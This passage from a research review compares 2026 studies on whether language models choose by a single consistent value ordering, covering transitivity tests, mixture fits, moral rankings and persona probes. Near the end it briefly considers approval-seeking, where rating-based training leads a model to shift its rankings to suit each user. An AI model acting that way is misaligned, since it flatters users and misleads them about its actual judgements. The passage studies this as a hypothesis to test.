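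Sampling error alone will produce some shortfalls. To estimate their size, the researchers fitted the closest pattern in which an item's chance of winning rises with the gap between its average win rate and the other item's. They assumed no particular formula for this rise. They then simulated 1,000 sets of choices from the fitted pattern. The real shortfalls were larger than the simulated ones for nearly every model and list.

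Mixing prompts or presentation orders didn't explain the excess, because it remained when the researchers analysed each combination of prompt and order separately. Its size varied widely. The median excess was 9.2 points for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas, but only 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations.

The test assumes that every item is equally noisy, but Mazeika and colleagues' fit lets the noise differ between items. Suppose x, y and z have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and the utility of x has a standard deviation of 3 while the other two hardly vary. Then y beats z almost every time, but x beats z only about 75% of the time, nearly 25 points less often than y does, even though a single ordering puts x above y. Some of the excess could therefore come from choices being noisier for some items than for others.

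Unequal noise can't explain a cycle in majority choices, because the item with the higher mean still wins more than half the time. Chawla and colleagues report such a cycle in GPT-OSS 20B, which tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

### How many orderings a mixture finds

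The researchers next fitted a mixture of up to five orderings. In the fitted process, each answer comes from one ordering, drawn at random according to the orderings' weights. The model then either tosses a fair coin or chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula with that ordering's scores. To summarise the weights π₁, π₂ and so on, the researchers calculate an effective number of orderings,

exp(−Σ πₖ ln πₖ).

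One ordering with all the weight gives 1, two orderings weighted 90% and 10% give about 1.4, and five equally weighted ones give 5. A dagger in the table marks a fit that converged poorly.

| Model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64† | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
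| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49† | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81† | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97† |

DeepSeek's result of 4.89 orderings is close to the maximum of five, and in trials on artificial data the method became less reliable when the true number was five. It is therefore safer to conclude that several orderings are needed to explain DeepSeek's moral choices than to conclude that five are.

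Gemma 4 31B's single moral ordering favors saving children and pregnant women over executives and criminals. It resembles the largest of three orderings that the researchers found in human votes on the same dilemmas, with a rank correlation of 0.68. The second human ordering, with 26% of the weight, favors doctors, executives and people who obey the law. A model could pick up the majority's ranking from training on pooled ratings, but it could also learn it from text. Having one ordering doesn't make Gemma 4 31B fully consistent, since it still had a median excess of 3.3 points on the first test with these dilemmas.

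The results for cities and isotopes make the mixtures harder to interpret. Cities have only one true ranking by population, yet fitting the answers of four of the seven models required two or more orderings. DeepSeek's largest component ranks Denver 41st of the 50 cities, but two smaller components with a combined weight of 41% rank it third. These different rankings evidently don't reflect different sets of values. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion, meaning persistent mistakes about particular items.

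A mixture on moral dilemmas could reflect the same kind of confusion. A model might be unsure what a description implies about a person and interpret it differently from one answer to the next. It might also compare people by age in one pair and by profession in another, which can produce cycles without a change in values. The researchers acknowledge that they have no independent check on what the components represent, and that noise shared between items could look like several orderings.

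The number of orderings also depends on the subject. Gemma 4 31B has one for moral dilemmas and about three for jokes, while Qwen 3.6 35B has nearly three for moral dilemmas and one for jokes. The moral results for DeepSeek and GPT-OSS lend some support to the idea that models use several orderings, but those for Gemma 4 31B fit a single ordering better. The prompts did not describe a user, so a model that used several orderings was switching between them by chance or in response to small changes in the prompt, rather than adapting to a user's politics.

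### Ranking moral principles

A second test from 2026 seems to point the other way. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues asked five models which of two wrongs was morally worse. Each wrong violated one of seven principles: authority, emotional care, physical care, fairness, liberty, loyalty or sanctity. The researchers wrote out all 21 pairs of principles at six levels of severity and in two presentation orders, which gave 12 choice sets per model and 60 in all.

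They did not sample repeated answers. They read the probabilities that the model assigned to "1" and "2" as its next word, before it had written anything, and compared them with three standards:

| Standard | What it requires | Choice sets that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak single ranking | The higher-ranked principle wins every pair with a probability of at least 50% | 36 of 60 |
| Strict single ranking | The higher-ranked principle wins every pair with a probability of at least 90% | 8 of 60 |
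| Mixture of rankings | Some mixture of rankings gives exactly the observed probabilities | 13 of 60 |

The 36 sets are far more than chance would produce. Only 5,040 of the 2,097,152 possible patterns of choice over 21 pairs fit a ranking, so random choices would meet the weak standard about once in 400 attempts. GPT-5.2 came closest to having one firm ranking, meeting the weak standard in 10 of its 12 sets and the strict one in six.

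The rankings themselves were much less stable. In 26 of 30 cases, presenting the same pairs in reverse order changed the ranking or changed which choices contradicted it. This comparison is strict, since a swap between two nearly tied principles counts as a change, but some changes were far larger. In one of Grok's sets, reversing the order moved physical care from the most serious of the seven to the second least serious.

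For the four models other than GPT-5.2, the results are closest to what we would expect if the models had no stable ordering. Each set of choices often fits a ranking, but the ranking depends on which wrong is presented first. Mazeika and colleagues would average over the two orders of presentation and might count many of these pairs as ties, whereas Wasson and colleagues count the change as a failure because the order of presentation is morally irrelevant.

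The rankings may also partly reflect the severity of the violations rather than the principles violated. Human raters had judged the physical-care violations more severe than the loyalty violations at every level, so a model that responded only to severity would also tend to rank physical care near the top and loyalty near the bottom.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Chawla and colleagues reject the hypothesis that models choose by a single noisy ordering, and they often find several orderings. Wasson and colleagues, however, find that a single ranking fits more choice sets than a mixture of rankings does. Much of this difference comes from how strict the tests are.

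Suppose a model chooses A over B 95% of the time, B over C 95% of the time, and A over C 85% of the time. These choices pass the weak test for a single ranking, because each is made more than half the time. They fail strong stochastic transitivity, which requires at least 95% for the last pair. They also fail the mixture test, because if 95% of the orderings put A above B and 95% put B above C, at least 90% must put A above C. The same choices can therefore count as one ranking in Wasson and colleagues' study and as evidence against one noisy ranking in Chawla and colleagues'.

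The mixture tests also differ. Wasson and colleagues test whether a mixture can match the choice probabilities, while Chawla and colleagues test whether a mixture predicts held-out choices better than a single set of Bradley-Terry scores. Their mixture did as well or better in most cases, but a mixture can predict better than a single set of scores without matching the probabilities exactly.

Pooling answers can also change the test results. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over all 12 sets, four of the five models passed both the weak single-ranking test and the mixture test. Gemini had failed the mixture test in every individual set. Averaging moves probabilities away from 0 and 1, where the mixture test allows little error. Chawla and colleagues' main analysis pools eight combinations of prompt and presentation order. Their separate analyses of each combination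 show that pooling didn't cause the rule violations, but not how many orderings are needed to fit each combination's answers. If a model ranks people differently under different wordings, a mixture fitted to the pooled answers could include a separate ordering for each wording.

The studies also differed in whether models reasoned before choosing. Chawla and colleagues included DeepSeek-R1 and some other models that reason in writing, which may raise different considerations each time, while Wasson and colleagues turned reasoning off. Wasson and colleagues also tested mostly large commercial systems, so some of the difference in results may come from the models themselves. Running both analyses on the same models and choices would show how much of the disagreement remains.

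### New options and dollar amounts

An ordering is more informative if it predicts choices between options that were not used to build it. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this by making some of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes better or worse. For example, a model that prefers public housing to a tax cut should still prefer the housing if it is better built at the same price.

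The researchers built 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of an outcome from least to most desirable. They compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each. A coherent model should choose the outcome at least as often after each improvement. The table shows how often each of the three sizes of GPT-5.4 did so at every step of a ladder.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
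|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The largest model did worse than Mini in both columns, which is evidence against a simple link between size and coherence. Reasoning made more difference than size. The measure is strict, because one small dip anywhere on the ladder counts as a failure. It also relies on other models' judgement, since Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the ladders and GPT-5.5 checked that each step was an improvement. A model that consistently ranked outcomes differently from them would look incoherent.

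These results weaken the case for one precise ordering but don't rule out a rough one. They also bear on Mazeika and colleagues' view of order effects, since a model that is truly indifferent between two outcomes should respond when one of them improves.

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models a description of a user's preferences and asked for judgements on that user's behalf about flights, apartments and hotels. They asked how much the user would pay for one item, and how far the price of one offer would have to change to make it as attractive as another. Suppose a model estimates that the user would pay $300 for one flight and $380 for another. If both flights cost the same, it should estimate that the price of the second would have to rise by $80 to make them equally attractive. If it estimates $30, no single set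 of dollar values fits its answers.

The researchers averaged over repeated answers to remove random variation and still found large, persistent inconsistencies, especially between the two kinds of question. So a model may not apply one set of values even when answering for the same user. The inconsistencies concern amounts more than order; in the example, the second flight comes out ahead both times. The test also measures how a model represents someone else's preferences, so it is evidence about how reliably a chatbot could tailor its answers rather than about what it would choose for itself.

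### Prompted personas in one network

The clearest evidence that a model can choose by several orderings comes from studies that assign it a persona. Mazeika and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B answer their policy questions as various American politicians. The utilities fitted to its answers as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.13 for Sanders and Donald Trump. A one-line instruction can therefore greatly change a model's rankings, though a user's passing remarks may not have the same effect.

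Gilg and colleagues studied what such personas have in common internally. A probe trained on the default Assistant's choices between tasks partly predicted an "evil" persona's choices (0.243), although the two sets of choices were slightly negatively correlated (−0.146).

A further experiment suggests why. The researchers paired each of 500 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic, supplied an answer that complied, and read the probe's score. When Gemma 3 27B was acting as the Assistant, the harmless version scored 4.52 points higher on average, but when it was acting as the evil persona, the harmful version scored 1.15 points higher. A comparison probe that could use only the meaning of the text, not Gemma's internal activity, did not show this reversal. The direction in Gemma's activity seems to represent something like "good by the current persona's standards".

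The pattern also held for personas other than the evil one. Among seven personas, a probe trained on any one predicted the choices of each of the others better than the similarity between their choices would suggest. Each probe's predictions were also skewed towards the persona it was trained on, and the researchers found no clear set of preferences shared by all seven.

These results favour the view that the model chooses by several orderings. If it had fixed values and changed only its tone, it would have ranked the tasks the same way under every persona. The experiment doesn't rule out approval-seeking, since the user had asked for an evil character and a model that sought approval might also have followed that instruction.

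### The missing comparison before and after rating-based training

None of the comparisons above shows how training on user ratings affects the consistency of a model's choices. Mazeika and colleagues list only chat models, which had all already been through later training. A rise in coherence from small chat models to large ones could come from better language modelling, more thorough later training or both.

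Researchers also disagree about what makes models alike. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models have more similar utilities, and suggest this is because the models first learn from overlapping text. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 106 models' answers to survey-style questions with those of about 95,000 people. The models' stated values clustered much more tightly than the people's. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to alignment training, the later stages that make a model helpful and safe, but comparing finished models can't show which explanation is right.

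Mazeika and colleagues came closest to a before-and-after test when they deliberately changed a model's utilities. They used Llama 3.3 70B to simulate American citizens with backgrounds drawn from census data. On average, half were Democrats and half were Republicans. Six simulated citizens voted on each pair of outcomes. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to choose each outcome as often as the citizens had. On new pairs, its agreement with the majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. In open-ended questions, it named its highest-utility option 30.0% of the time, down from 36.6%.

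This shows that training can change which outcomes a model chooses. But the votes came from simulated citizens choosing between outcomes, not from users rating a chatbot's answers. The prompts also contained no information about who had voted, so the model could not learn one ranking for Democrats and another for Republicans. Training on thumbs up and down can make this possible, because the user who rates an answer usually also wrote the prompt. Bhatia and colleagues followed models through training on preference data, but they measured the models' stances on political topics, not whether their choices fit an ordering.

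The checkpoints proposed earlier for measuring stated values would also work for measuring choices. At each checkpoint, a researcher would give the model the same forced choices in a conversation with a conservative and in one with a tenants' organiser, then fit utilities to each set of choices. Correlating the two sets of utilities would show how closely the model's ordering with one user matches its ordering with the other, and correlating repeat runs with the same user would show how stable each ordering is.

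Suppose, with invented numbers, that the correlation between a model's rankings for different users is 0.90 before training on ratings and 0.40 afterwards, while an otherwise identical model trained without ratings stays at 0.88. If the correlation between repeat runs for the same user stays at 0.95, training on ratings has taught the model to use a consistent but different ranking for each kind of user. If that correlation also falls to 0.40, the training has made the model's choices less stable in general. To distinguish different rankings from approval-seeking, the researcher would also need to test choices that the user never sees and in which the model gives something up.
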